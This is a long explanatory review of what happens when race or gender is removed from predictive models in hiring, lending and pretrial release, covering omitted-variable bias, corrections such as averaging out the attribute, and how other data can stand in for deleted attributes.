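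If the other columns carry no information about race, the part of a person's squared bonus that comes from belonging to a group is proportional to 1/s − 1, where s is the group's share of the training data. The training data came from interviewed applicants, so the recruiters' shares in the table are a reasonable estimate of s. With those shares, 1/s − 1 is roughly 0.8 for an Asian applicant, 2 for a White applicant, 19 for a Black applicant and 21 for a Hispanic applicant. On the same scale, the average squared bonus across the training data is about 100, because each independent column adds 1.

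If race were hidden, Black and Hispanic applicants would therefore lose about a fifth of an average squared bonus, White applicants about 2%, and Asian applicants just under 1%. In reality, columns such as region of study reveal something about race, which changes how much each group loses, but any difference between White and Asian applicants would have to come from a very small total.

The bonus can thus explain much of what Black and Hispanic applicants lost. It is a poor explanation for the 10 interviews in every 100 that White applicants lost, because the model had treated White and Asian applicants as almost equally familiar. The shares in the table support this. Asian applicants lost 23% of their interviews and White applicants lost 18% when the aware supervised model was replaced by the aware exploring model, which adds the bonus, so being Asian was at most a slightly greater disadvantage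 than being White.

### Testing the second explanation: the value of a top school

The second explanation concerns the predicted score. Li and colleagues measured how strongly attending a highly ranked university was associated with a high score in each group. In the aware model, Asian applicants got the least credit for it. A blind model can't vary the credit for a given school by group, and they found that blinding raised Asian applicants' credit for elite education relative to other groups.

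This is a more promising explanation for a shift between two large groups, but the evidence for it has two problems. The first is that the article and its appendix describe the supporting chart differently. The article says the chart shows the model's beliefs about quality, while the appendix notes describe a correlation between attending a top-50 American university and the model's scores. An exploring model's scores include the bonus, so a weak correlation among Asian applicants could mean that the model predicted lower quality for Asian graduates of top schools, or that Asian applicants from other schools had unusual files and so received large bonuses. A correlation also depends on how widely scores vary within a group for other reasons, so it doesn't show how many points a top school adds.

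The second problem is that an ordinary logistic regression can't treat schools differently by race without an interaction, which is a column that combines the two facts (for example, "Asian and attended a top-50 school"). The model gives each column one weight. If it has only separate columns for race and for attending a top-50 school, the school adds the same amount to everyone's total before the conversion to a probability, so it can't add less for Asian graduates.

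Li and colleagues don't name any such columns when they describe the inputs, but they don't list all 106 either. They say that blinding stops the model from assigning race-specific returns, which suggests that the model had some of these columns. If it did, the explanation could be correct as written. Otherwise, the differences between groups in the chart must come from something else, such as the bonus, the conversion to a probability or other traits that top-school graduates in each group tend to share.

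A simpler possibility is that the aware model gave White applicants higher predicted scores than Asian applicants with otherwise identical files, wherever they had studied. Deleting race would remove that advantage directly. The supervised model's choices are consistent with this. Without any bonus, it selected White applicants at 1.41 times their share of applications and Asian applicants at 0.95 times theirs, even though Asian applicants had relatively high hire rates. This is only weak evidence, because other columns could have produced the same pattern.

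The study doesn't separate the effect of blinding on the predicted score from its effect on the bonus, because the researchers removed the group columns from both. Two more runs would help, one with the columns removed only from the prediction and one with them removed only from the bonus. A blind supervised model would also help, since it has no bonus. Even then the separation would be imperfect, because each model's picks become part of its later training data.

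### Women's shares and a change of label

In 2018 and 2019, women made up 34% of both applicants and the people recruiters interviewed. Their share of those selected was 41% under the supervised model and 38% under the exploring model. The supervised model has no exploration bonus, so women's gain over the recruiters' choices must have come from their predicted scores, and exploration, if anything, reduced that gain slightly.

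Li and colleagues say that women's share stayed above the recruiters' level after blinding, but the published charts of the blind model show only race and ethnicity. They removed gender at the same time as race, so the study can't show the effect of removing gender alone.

The researchers also trained models to predict whether the firm would make an offer, even if the applicant declined it. This changed the results about as much as blinding did. When the exploring model with demographic data predicted offers instead of hires, the Black and Hispanic share of the applicants it selected was 15% rather than 24%, and the White share was 47% rather than 33%. The supervised model's Black and Hispanic share fell to just over 1%. The 24% therefore reflects the choice to predict hires as well as the effect of exploration. There is no blind version of the offer model, so it is unknown whether blinding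 would again have favoured Asian applicants.

Neither label measures how well people did the job. The firm had mid-year performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired in the analysis period. Among them, those with higher human scores were less likely to get a top rating, so the ratings give no sign that recruiters were passing over applicants who were likely to be hired to find better workers.

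### The comparison with a quota

A quota changes group shares more directly. Li and colleagues tested one by ranking applicants with the supervised model that used demographic data and requiring those selected to match the make-up of the applicant pool. The estimated hiring yield fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters', compared with close to 30% for both the supervised and exploring models without a quota.

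Their explanation is that a university admits a whole class at once and can compare all its applicants, while a firm that hires continuously has to apply the quota to small batches. They used batches of 100 applications, and the quota model took about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each, however strong or weak the candidates in that batch were. The exploring model picked more Black and Hispanic applicants overall, but it could take several from one batch and none from the next.

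Small batches also explain why the quota overshot. The recruiters held fewer than six interviews per 100 applications, and one person out of six is 17%, well above the 13% of applicants who were Black or Hispanic. The quota model ended up with a 19% Black or Hispanic share.

The timing problem is real, but it can't explain most of the fall in the yield. Suppose the firm would have hired none of the Black and Hispanic applicants chosen under the quota, who were 19% of the people selected. If the other 81% had still had the supervised model's yield of 32%, the overall yield would have been 26%. For the overall yield to drop to 10%, the yield among White and Asian applicants must also have fallen by more than half. Matching the pool also changed the balance between White and Asian applicants, and the estimate is noisy, but the paper doesn't explain why people outside the groups the quota was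 meant to help would have done so much worse.

The result is therefore weak evidence against quotas in general. A quota applied to a month's applications, or one that only set a yearly minimum, might have reduced the yield much less. The comparison still shows that the blind exploring model, without using race, reached a Black and Hispanic share close to the applicant pool's and had a much higher estimated yield.

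### One firm's old records

The researchers ran the models on past applications, so the models did not affect who got an interview. The models could learn only from applicants they selected whom the recruiters had also chosen. This slowed their learning and could also have biased it. If recruiters had interviewed only the strongest people with some unusual background, a model trained on their good results would overrate everyone else with that background and keep picking them. The comparison of strict and lenient recruiters found no sign of this, but it tests for an average pattern across all applicants and could miss a problem confined to a small group.

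A live system might also change behaviour in ways that old records can't capture. Interviewers might react differently to a new mix of candidates, and applicants might rewrite their résumés to suit the model. Li and colleagues say that if many firms explored, they might compete for the same overlooked people and each gain less than a firm exploring alone.

The makeup of the applicant pool limits how far the results apply. Few employers have a majority of Asian applicants, many of them educated abroad. In a pool that was 70% White, the interview places freed by removing demographic data might go to a different group. Deleting race can move interviews between two well-represented groups, but the direction and size of the shift at this firm don't predict what would happen at other employers.

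The shares also depend partly on chance, because the researchers trained the models on random samples balanced between hires and non-hires. With more than 2,000 interviews, a drop from 24% to 14% is too large to be explained by chance differences in who applied. But the published results give only one set of shares for each model, so they don't show how much the shares would vary with a different random sample.

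Nobody appears to have repeated the study elsewhere. Li and colleagues released it as a working paper in 2020, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published it online in 2025 and in an issue in 2026. By May 2026, the economics index RePEc listed about 25 works that cite the study, none with a title that identified it as a replication or a comment. The closest in method is Komiyama and Noda's bandit model, which is theoretical. The data and code are in a public archive, so other researchers could run the missing comparisons on this firm's records. They would need another firm's records to find out whether the shift towards Asian applicants was peculiar to this one.

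## How the predicted score changes when other variables take over

A supervised model has no exploration bonus, so removing race and gender can change its choices only through the predicted score. The remaining variables pick up part of the average difference between groups, and the model replaces weights that differed by group with a compromise set for everyone. Either change can reorder people within the same race or gender, which is rarely the purpose of removing these variables.

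### Columns that absorb a group difference

Suppose a model predicts the chance of being hired from three yes/no columns. Attending a top school adds 10 percentage points, having done an internship adds 12, and belonging to group A instead of group B adds 8. The groups are the same size, but three-quarters of top-school graduates belong to A, compared with a quarter of everyone else. Internships are equally common in both groups and at all schools.

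If the developer deletes the group column and retrains the model, the weight on school changes according to the omitted-variable formula:

blind weight = aware weight + group effect × the group's association with the variable

The association is how much more common group A is among people who have the trait than among people who don't, with the other remaining columns held fixed. Here it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the weight on a top school rises to 10 + 8 × 0.5 = 14. If the shares were reversed, the association would be −0.5 and the weight would fall to 6. The weight on internships stays at 12 because internships are unrelated to group.

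Economists call the difference omitted-variable bias, but 14 is the right figure for the blind model because, among all applicants, top-school graduates do get hired 14 points more often than others. The figure is wrong only within each group. For example, one member of B might have an internship and an ordinary school, and another a top school and no internship. The aware model ranks the first 2 points ahead, while the blind model ranks the second 2 points ahead. The same reversal happens between two such members of A.

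For an individual, the change in score equals the group effect multiplied by the gap between the group membership that the rest of the file predicts and the person's actual membership. A hypothetical from Yang and Dobbie shows how uneven this is. They imagine 50 Black and 50 White defendants, of whom 80% and 30% respectively have a criminal record, and predict who will miss a court date. With race in the model, a record adds 54.1 points to the predicted risk and being Black adds 33.0. Without race, a record adds 70.7. Their weights give these predicted risks, in percent:

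| Defendant | Aware model | Blind model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, with a record | 90.9 | 81.8 | −9.1 |
| Black, no record | 36.8 | 11.1 | −25.7 |
| White, with a record | 57.9 | 81.8 | +23.9 |
| White, no record | 3.8 | 11.1 | +7.3 |

Scores change most for people whose files are unusual for their group, as they did with the exploration bonus. Blinding narrows the average gap in predicted risk between Black and White defendants from 60 points to 35. It also makes the model give a record more weight than it deserves as a predictor among defendants of the same race, and Black defendants are more likely to have a record.

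The formula is exact for linear models fitted by least squares. It is only approximate for a logistic regression, like the one in the hiring study, because removing a predictive variable also changes the scale of the other weights.

### One weight for two groups

The formula assumes that a top school adds the same amount to everyone's chance of being hired. Suppose instead that it adds 4 points for members of group A and 20 for members of group B. The groups are again the same size, with equal numbers of top-school graduates, and applicants from ordinary schools have a 20% chance of being hired in both. An aware model can represent the difference with an interaction or a separate formula for each group. A blind model has to use one figure for everyone, and the best is the average, 12. Compared with the aware model, it scores A's top-school graduates 8 points higher and B's 8 points lower.

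School is unrelated to group here, so it doesn't act as a proxy for group. To see which applicants are ranked in the wrong order, we can add two qualifications that are worth the same in both groups: an internship (10 points) and relevant work experience (15 points). Each applicant below has exactly one of the three advantages.

| Applicant's one advantage | True chance in A | True chance in B | Blind score |
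|---|---|---|---|
| Top school | 24 | 40 | 32 |
| Internship | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Work experience | 35 | 35 | 35 |

In group A, the top-school graduate overtakes the intern, even though the intern was the better prospect by 6 points. In group B, the graduate was the strongest of the three but drops behind the applicant with work experience. More generally, top-school graduates in A wrongly overtake anyone in their group with a qualification worth between 4 and 12 points, while those in B wrongly fall behind anyone with one worth between 12 and 20.

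Interviews can also shift from one group to another. If these six people compete for three interviews, the aware model picks B's graduate and the two applicants with work experience. The blind model picks the same two experienced applicants, but A's graduate and B's graduate tie for the third interview, although B's is 16 percentage points more likely to be hired. The hiring study's account of elite education would produce this kind of shift, with Asian applicants in the position of group A.

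When the groups are unequal in size, the blind weight is closer to the larger group's weight. If A had nine times as many members as B, with top schools equally common in both, the blind weight would be 5.6. Top-school graduates in A would each gain 1.6 points, and those in B would each lose 14.4.

### Fintech loans with and without gender

American lenders leave race and gender out of their underwriting models, according to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025). Comparing lending decisions made with and without gender therefore requires data from a lender that recorded it. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) uses a public data set of more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international fintech company that makes consumer loans. Kelley and colleagues trained logistic regressions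 and machine-learning models under three regimes: lenders may use gender in the model, they may collect it but not use it in individual decisions, or they may neither collect nor use it.

*How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, a co-author's account in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that removing gender increased discrimination by nearly 2.8 times and cut profit by about 0.25%. The discrimination measure was based on positive predictive value, the percentage of approvals that turn out to be correct, calculated separately for men and women. If the women a lender approves repay more reliably than the men, that suggests women had to meet a higher standard.

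The article explains the result with an example in which women are more likely to repay than men with the same work experience, so a woman with three years of experience is as likely to repay as a man with five. But women have less experience on average and make up only about 20% of past borrowers. A model without gender turns down everyone with three years of experience, because most past borrowers with that much experience were men and its prediction mostly reflects how they repaid.

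Under the rule for individual changes, if a fifth of the people with a given file are women and the model scores them higher than the men, deleting gender lowers each woman's score by four-fifths of the gap and raises each man's by one-fifth. Each woman's score changes more because women are the smaller group, even though the model no longer distinguishes between women and men.

Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* reports that in one simulation, letting lenders use gender cut women's rejection rate by 30–50% and left men's unchanged. Lenders can approve everyone who looks profitable because they have no fixed number of places to fill, so a correction for one group need not lead to more rejections in another. In hiring, the same result would require more interviews.

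The evidence for the direction of the effect is good, but the evidence for its size is weaker. A ratio of 2.8 can describe a large or small increase, depending on the initial gap. Positive predictive value is an average over everyone approved, so it can differ between men and women held to the same approval threshold if one group has more applicants far above it. The selective-labels problem also applies, because the data come only from people who received loans.

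Kelley and colleagues found that the discrimination in the logistic regressions came from omitted-variable bias. In the machine-learning models, most of it came from changes in the training procedure once gender was removed, including which variables the procedure built and kept. Smith School of Business describes variables that drop out because their predictive power depended on gender. This could happen if, for example, a trait raises the chance of repayment by 10 points for women and lowers it by 10 for an equal number of men. Its average effect is then zero, so a program that discards useless variables will discard it. Even so, the machine-learning models were more accurate, more profitable and less discriminatory than the logistic regressions.

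In *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that developers should first train on every relevant variable, including sensitive ones, so that early screening doesn't discard patterns specific to a minority. *Gender-Differentiated Digital Credit Algorithms Using Machine Learning* studied a large fintech lender in Mexico and found that splitting the model by gender could make credit allocation fairer without substantively affecting predictive performance.

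Where lenders can collect gender but not use it to score applicants, Kelley and colleagues tested ways of using it only in training. They tried rebalancing the training data by dropping men or duplicating women. If women become half of the borrowers with a given file, each woman loses half of the women's advantage instead of four-fifths. But each man now receives half of it, so the lender approves some men who are poor risks, and profit falls. They also tried using gender to choose the model's settings, such as how many variables it keeps, but not to estimate its weights. This reduced discrimination and lowered profit only slightly.

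They also tried predicting gender from the rest of the file, using a second model trained where collecting gender is legal. Its predictions were up to 91% accurate. Using them in place of recorded gender cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. A lender that does this is using gender in the score again, but with some errors. A woman whom the second model misclassifies as a man loses the same advantage she would lose under the blind model.

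### Training with the attribute, then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, devised the method that Yang and Dobbie adopted. It trains the model with the protected attribute, then gives everyone the attribute's average value when scoring. Every other variable keeps the weight it had when the attribute was included, so none of those weights shifts to capture the group difference.

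In the hiring example with three columns, a top school is worth 10 points again and an internship is still worth 12. Everyone receives 4 points for group (8 × 0.5), so the intern again scores higher than the graduate in both groups.

The averaged model is less accurate overall. Least squares finds the weights with the smallest average squared error for the columns available at scoring, so any other weights, including the averaged model's, must do at least as badly on the training data. The averaged model loses the predictive power a variable has from standing in for group, but keeps the power it has within groups. Pope and Sydnor find that their method keeps more accuracy than banning contentious variables such as postcodes and credit scores, which loses both kinds of predictive power.

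Averaging does not correct for effects that differ by group. In the example where a top school adds 4 points in group A and 20 in group B, setting everyone's group to one half makes a top school add 12 points for everyone, as it did in the blind model. Correcting that error requires giving different scores to people in A and B whose files are identical.

### A test on New York's pretrial records

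Yang and Dobbie tried the averaging method on 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, all involving Black or White men released before trial. 76% of the men were Black. The outcome was a missed court date, which occurred in 15% of cases. The inputs resembled those of the Public Safety Assessment: age, current charges, past convictions and past missed court dates, along with average income in the county of arrest.

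With everything else held equal, Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court. When race was removed from the model, being ten years older lowered the predicted risk of missing court by 2.8 points instead of 2.6, and a drink-driving charge lowered it by 7.2 points instead of 6.4. White defendants were older on average and three times as likely to face a drink-driving charge, so both variables captured part of the racial difference. By the omitted-variable formula, the 0.8-point change for drink-driving implies that men facing that charge were about 23 points less likely to be Black than men with otherwise similar files.

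The weights on criminal history barely changed. Each past missed court date added 2.4 points whether or not the model included race, in contrast to the 16.6-point jump for a criminal record in the hypothetical. A variable can be strongly correlated with race and still absorb little of the group difference, because how much it absorbs depends on the correlation that remains after accounting for the other variables.

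Yang and Dobbie also tested a second correction, training a model on White defendants alone and applying its weights to everyone. They did this because police may arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, which would make an arrest record a better guide to past behaviour among White defendants. Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the 50% or 70% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. All figures are percentages.

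| Model | Black share of those released (50% released) | Black share of those released (70% released) | Missed court (50% released) | Missed court (70% released) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 63.6 | 69.0 | 8.35 | 10.13 |
| Blind | 69.5 | 71.8 | 8.38 | 10.20 |
| Race averaged out | 70.4 | 72.2 | 8.40 | 10.23 |
| Trained on White defendants only | 70.3 | 71.8 | 8.42 | 10.29 |

Simply deleting race accounted for most of the change. With half of the defendants released, it raised the Black share of those released by 5.9 percentage points, and averaging out race added another 0.9. Yang and Dobbie describe the reduction in Black detention under their corrections as substantial. They estimate that about 3,500 more Black defendants would have been released over the five years than under the blind model, with 76 more missed court appearances. Because the number of releases is fixed, about 3,500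 fewer White defendants would have been released.

The correction based on White defendants was less dependable. With 70% released, it did no better than the blind model on the Black share, and with 90% released, 12.9% of those freed missed court, compared with 12.6% under the blind model. Its weights were also very different. Being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by only 1.2 points, and a property charge raised it by 2.6 points but lowered it by 1.3 in the model trained on everyone. The problem of averaging unlike effects was therefore present in these records too, and neither correction solves it. Training on White defendants only replaces an average, weighted toward Black defendants because there were more of them, with the pattern of one group.

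Deletion and averaging lost little accuracy here, partly because the predictions were not very accurate to begin with. All the inputs together, race included, explained less than 5% of the variation in who missed court. Where the group column predicts more, both methods could lose much more accuracy. The simulations also cover only people whom judges had released, about 85% of those eligible.

Deleting the protected attribute hurt the protected group in the lending results and helped it in the pretrial results, and the formula explains both. Deleting gender removed an advantage for women, who repaid better than their files suggested, while deleting race removed a penalty for Black defendants, who missed court more often than their files suggested. A developer needs to know the sign of the group effect before asking whether a correction is worthwhile, and estimating it requires data on group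 membership.

### Why using the attribute in training is contested

As far as Yang and Dobbie knew in 2020, nobody was using either of their corrections. They attribute this to the belief that the law forbids any use of race, even in training. They respond that the corrections use race in training only to keep it from influencing the scores. They quote Žliobaitė and Custers, who argue that developers need sensitive data while building a model to make sure the finished model does not discriminate.

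People disagree partly about which differences count as unfair. Yang and Dobbie treat every proxy effect as unwarranted because they see no principled way to separate acceptable proxies from unacceptable ones. Someone who thinks a court should use the most accurate prediction available from a defendant's record would see the averaged weights as a distortion. The correction also removes only the part of a variable's weight that comes from its correlation with recorded race. If an arrest record partly reflects poverty, and poverty makes people miss court regardless of race, the weight still includes poverty's effect.

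A developer who trains on a single group must also choose which group. The developer could train on White defendants and apply the result to Black ones, or do the reverse, and nothing in the formula favors either option. Yang and Dobbie say the choice should depend on whose records are least distorted by discrimination, which is a judgement about policing that developers cannot make from the data alone.

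Kleinberg and colleagues, whose proposal Yang and Dobbie discuss, would instead use race more. They favour letting every weight differ by race, which gives the most accurate ranking within each group. They would then set a separate cut-off for each group to get the racial composition that society wants. This is the only option here that corrects the misranking in the two-group example. Yang and Dobbie agree that it is statistically better but doubt that American courts would allow it.

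### The best prediction when the attribute is missing

Averaging out race leaves the groups with different average scores whenever their files differ. Some developers also want the distribution of scores to be the same in every group, which is called demographic parity. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) derive the most accurate way to get close to parity in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, both when the attribute is available at scoring and when it isn't. Their predictor minimises the squared distance from the ordinary prediction plus a penalty, λ, times the remaining difference between the groups. It gives the ordinary prediction when λ is zero and approaches full parity as λ grows without limit.

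When the attribute is missing, the solution needs two numbers for each file: the ordinary blind prediction, and a group signal that building on work by Divol and Gaucher they write as

Δ(x) = P(A | x)/P(A) − P(B | x)/P(B)

Δ measures how much more typical the file x is of group A than of group B. With two equal groups, a file whose owner has a 75% chance of belonging to A has a Δ of 1, and one whose owner has a 56% chance of belonging to B has a Δ of about −0.25. The method pairs files whose Δs have opposite signs and moves their predictions toward each other. If these two files are paired and their predictions start at 30 and 20, full parity puts both at 22. The prediction for the file with the larger Δ in absolute value moves 8 points, and the other moves 2.

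The best predictor that meets the parity goal without being given group membership therefore infers it from the rest of the file. A member of B whose file looks like a typical A file gets the adjustment meant for A, as happened to short-haired women in Lipton and colleagues' simulation. The aware model is the special case in which the file fully determines group, so everyone gets the adjustment meant for their own group.

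The form of the penalty determines whose scores change and by how much. One version moves everyone's score part of the way towards parity. Another equalises only the pairs that are easy to bring together, so some people receive full parity and others none. Generali Lince and colleagues regard this as a choice between ideas of fairness more than a technical detail. They also warn that exact parity can severely reduce accuracy.

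They also found that guessing each person's group and then applying the aware correction to the guess generally fails to produce parity. In their demonstration, it left the original gap between the groups in place. This is consistent with the success of guessed gender in the lending study, where Kelley and colleagues used the guess to recover lost predictive information and did not try to equalise the scores of men and women. A guess good enough to recover that information may still be useless for producing parity. The theory so far covers only two groups and assumes that the probabilities in Δ are known. In practice, a developer has to estimate them from records that include group membership.

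## How much the remaining data still reveal about race and gender

In the lending study, Kelley and colleagues predicted borrowers' gender from the rest of their files with up to 91% accuracy. Other datasets reveal much more or much less, and a developer can measure how much by using records that include race or gender. This shows what a model could infer about a person, but whether the inference changes anyone's score depends on the outcome the model predicts.

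### Training a second model to guess the attribute

Ceccon and colleagues train a second model to guess the protected attribute. They test it on pairs of people, one from each group, and count how often it ranks the two correctly. Statisticians call this share the AUC, and random guessing gives 50%. The second model ranked 69% of pairs correctly for race in the COMPAS criminal-justice data, 93% for gender in a standard income data set, and 99.8% for gender in chest X-rays. A better second model might score higher, so a low figure doesn't prove that the information is missing.

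Sometimes a single remaining column reveals most of the deleted information. Sharma (2026) points out in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that the family relationship column in the income data set includes the values "husband" and "wife". These values remain after the gender column is deleted. Country of birth similarly indicates race when the country is China, India or Vietnam. American lenders often don't know their applicants' race, so they routinely estimate it from surnames and addresses to check their models for bias.

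Some columns can also reveal a person's group only when combined. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use a German credit data set in which all the single people who borrowed money for a car are men. In their example, a man's age, savings, last loan, marital status and reason for borrowing guarantee that he is classed as a good risk. These facts don't include gender, but only men in the data fit all of them.

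Sonna and Grastien also prove that two programs can make the same decision about every real applicant even though one uses gender and the other uses a proxy. So an auditor learns little from changing "male" to "female" in a file and getting the same decision. The changed file may describe a kind of person who doesn't appear in the data, such as a single woman with a car loan.

A variable can reveal group membership within a narrow range of its values even if it seems almost unrelated to group membership overall. In one of Sharma's simulations, a group made up 20% of the population but about 91% of the people in one such range. A flexible model could treat people in that range differently, although the variable would have seemed harmless by either of two overall measures. Across all its values, it ranked only 52% of pairs correctly and had a correlation of 0.02 with group membership.

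Sharma's test for "proxy capacity" looks for such pockets. It divides a variable's values into regions, finds the region where the group's share is highest, and flags the variable if that share reaches a threshold:

threshold = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of everyone in the data, and B is how many times as common the region must be among members as among non-members. With B at 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, 83% for a group that makes up a fifth, and 37% for a group that makes up 3%. A flat threshold of 95% would almost never flag a proxy for the smallest group, because a region would have to be about 614 times as common among members as among non-members. Developers choose B themselves, and American regulators have given them no figure.

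### Schools that predict and schools that only signal

The school someone attended may reveal only their group, or it may also predict success within every group. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, half from group A and half from group B, and 160 members of A and 40 members of B attended a particular school. The table shows the percentage the firm would hire after an interview, under two assumptions about the school.

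| | A, attended | A, did not | B, attended | B, did not | All who attended | All who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School only signals group | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 26 | 18.5 |
| School also predicts within groups | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 36 | 18.5 |

In the top row, going to the school doesn't change anyone's chances. A blind model that has only the school column still scores attenders 7.5 points higher, because 80% of them belong to A. It ranks the 40 attenders from B above the 340 members of A who went elsewhere, although the firm would hire members of A three times as often as members of B.

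In the bottom row, the blind model gives attenders 17.5 extra points. Ten of these reflect a real difference within each group, and the other 7.5 come from the school's link to group A. Pope and Sydnor's averaging method would keep the 10 and remove the 7.5.

A second model trained to predict group would get the same result in both rows because the same people attended. To tell the two schools apart, a developer has to compare the outcomes of attenders and non-attenders within each group, which requires records of each person's group and outcome.

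People who talk about removing proxies may therefore disagree about what counts as one. Sharma cites a Federal Reserve definition under which a variable is a proxy only if all its predictive power comes from its association with the group. Under that definition, the school in the top row would be a proxy, but the one in the bottom row would not, despite its 7.5 points of group signal. Sharma objects that whether a variable is a proxy would then depend on the outcome being predicted. A school might be a proxy in a model of who gets hired and an ordinary predictor in a model of who passes an accounting exam.

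Sharma's test does not use outcomes, so it treats the two schools alike. With a low enough B, it would flag both, including the one that gives the employer useful information about members of either group. Lenders deal with this by judgement. For example, they have long accepted credit scores, even though the scores differ between racial groups. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* instead proposes a statistical test for a model's inputs, based on American employment law.

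### Facebook's audiences without protected fields

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool let advertisers upload a list of people and reach other users who resembled them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the company in March 2018. In a settlement a year later, Facebook agreed to make a restricted version for housing, credit and job advertisements. This version, called Special Ad Audiences, did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school, postcode or the "interested in" profile field. It could still use region, profession, field of study and online behaviour.

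Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the two tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They made lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, so they knew the gender, age or race of everyone on each list. They gave the same lists to both tools, asked each tool for the 1% of American users most similar to the people listed, and ran the same search engine advertisement to both audiences.

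With a list of women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advertisement through the original tool and 91.2% through the restricted one. With a list of men, men made up over 99% and over 95%, respectively. Viewers' ages also differed little between the tools. With lists of people aged 18 to 24, the average viewer was about 22 under both.

Facebook didn't report viewers' race, so the researchers measured it indirectly. They uploaded separate lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 White voters from North Carolina and used Facebook's estimates of audience size to work out how many of them each tool had included.

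| List and tool | Black voters included (%) | White voters included (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters, original tool | 61.0 | 16.0 |
| Black voters, restricted tool | 62.3 | 12.3 |
| White voters, original tool | 16.9 | 42.0 |
| White voters, restricted tool | 10.4 | 35.8 |

In this test, the restricted tool was slightly more skewed than the original. Starting from the Black list, it was 5.1 times as likely to include a Black voter as a White one, compared with 3.8 times for the original. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 new lists for each race, the restricted tool was slightly less skewed, so the restrictions probably made little difference. The estimates cover only voters whose race the researchers knew, a small part of each audience.

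The fields that the settlement removed included school and postcode, both well-known proxies for race, but did not include race itself. The result on race is therefore evidence about removing proxies as well as protected attributes, and it suggests that online behaviour contains enough information to replace them.

The experiment shows that information about gender survived the deletion. But a tool that receives a list made up entirely of women and looks for similar people is doing much the same job as a second model trained to guess gender. An ordinary employer's list also contains people who resemble one another in ways unrelated to gender, so the effects would usually be smaller.

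In a more realistic test, Sapiezynski and colleagues built an audience from about 11,000 Facebook employees. Men made up 88% of the people who saw a job advertisement through the restricted tool, compared with 54% when the audience came from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 alone made up 48%, compared with 15%. Some of any such skew comes from a later step, when a system decides which members of the audience see an advertisement, and removing fields from the audience tool can't affect that step. With the audience held constant, 72% of the people who saw an advertisement for supermarket jobs were women, while 66% of those who saw one for artificial-intelligence jobs were men.

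### Rebuilding race or just predicting better? Evidence from mortgages

A more powerful model can widen the gap between groups in two ways. It may infer the missing attribute from other columns, which Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, call triangulation. Or it may describe the relationship between the permitted inputs and the outcome more accurately, which they call flexibility.

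Suppose the risk of default rises steadily as income falls in a simple model, but jumps below a particular income in a flexible one. People below that income would pay higher interest under the flexible model. If Black borrowers were more likely to have incomes that low, the average Black borrower might pay more, even if the model could not identify who was Black.

Fuster and colleagues compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on American mortgages. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In their simulation of the loan market, the switch also widened differences in interest rates between and within groups, mainly because machine learning can fit more flexible relationships between borrowers' characteristics and default. A wider gap is therefore poor evidence that a model has inferred race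 from other data, and removing proxies for race would not necessarily close it.

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) puts more emphasis on how the remaining data can reveal the missing attribute. Gillis used a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston data set of mortgage applications to simulate a lender that learns from old mortgages and sets prices for new ones. According to the slides for Gillis (2023), *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing*, the model was trained on 2,000 past customers and its predictions were examined on 2,000 new ones.

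Gillis argues that each of the usual restrictions on inputs fails. If a lender excludes race, the model can still recover it from the other data, and the differences between groups may grow. If the lender also excludes familiar proxies such as postcodes, the model can recover race more accurately from the remaining columns than from those proxies. If the lender uses only a short list of approved inputs, its predictions get much worse, and those inputs may still be proxies for race.

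Limiting a model to a few inputs can also preserve an existing disadvantage. The widely used FICO credit score counts past mortgage payments but not rent paid on time, and rent payments are more common among minorities. Adding rent records could make predictions fairer but would also give the model more information that correlates with race. Gillis cites an American regulator's finding that one algorithmic lender's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Those figures are for all applicants, so they don't show that minorities gained.

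The simulation is better evidence about whether race can be recovered than about the size of price differences. The borrowers' files were real, but the data set did not record who later defaulted. Gillis estimated defaults by modelling which applications lenders had turned down and scaling the result to match published default rates. If race affected those rejections, it would also affect the simulated defaults, and recovering race would improve the model's predictions more than it would with real defaults.

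Gillis concludes that regulators should test the prices a model produces instead of inspecting its inputs. The argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. As Gillis notes, an algorithm would not use a protected characteristic unless it helped to predict the outcome. If the characteristic does help but has been removed, training for accuracy leads the model to use whatever combination of permitted columns can stand in for it.

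### Résumés read by language models

An employer that screens résumés with a language model can remove the candidate's name and pronouns, but the colleges, clubs and writing style remain. Sharma cites Anthis and colleagues (2025), who argue that general-purpose language models can't satisfy fairness through unawareness, partly because they can infer someone's group from almost any text.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such inferences change who gets an interview. They used 111 real résumés from information technology and varied only signals of race and gender, such as the name. Each model received one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the open models they tested treated Black and White candidates almost identically, with gaps under 2 percentage points.

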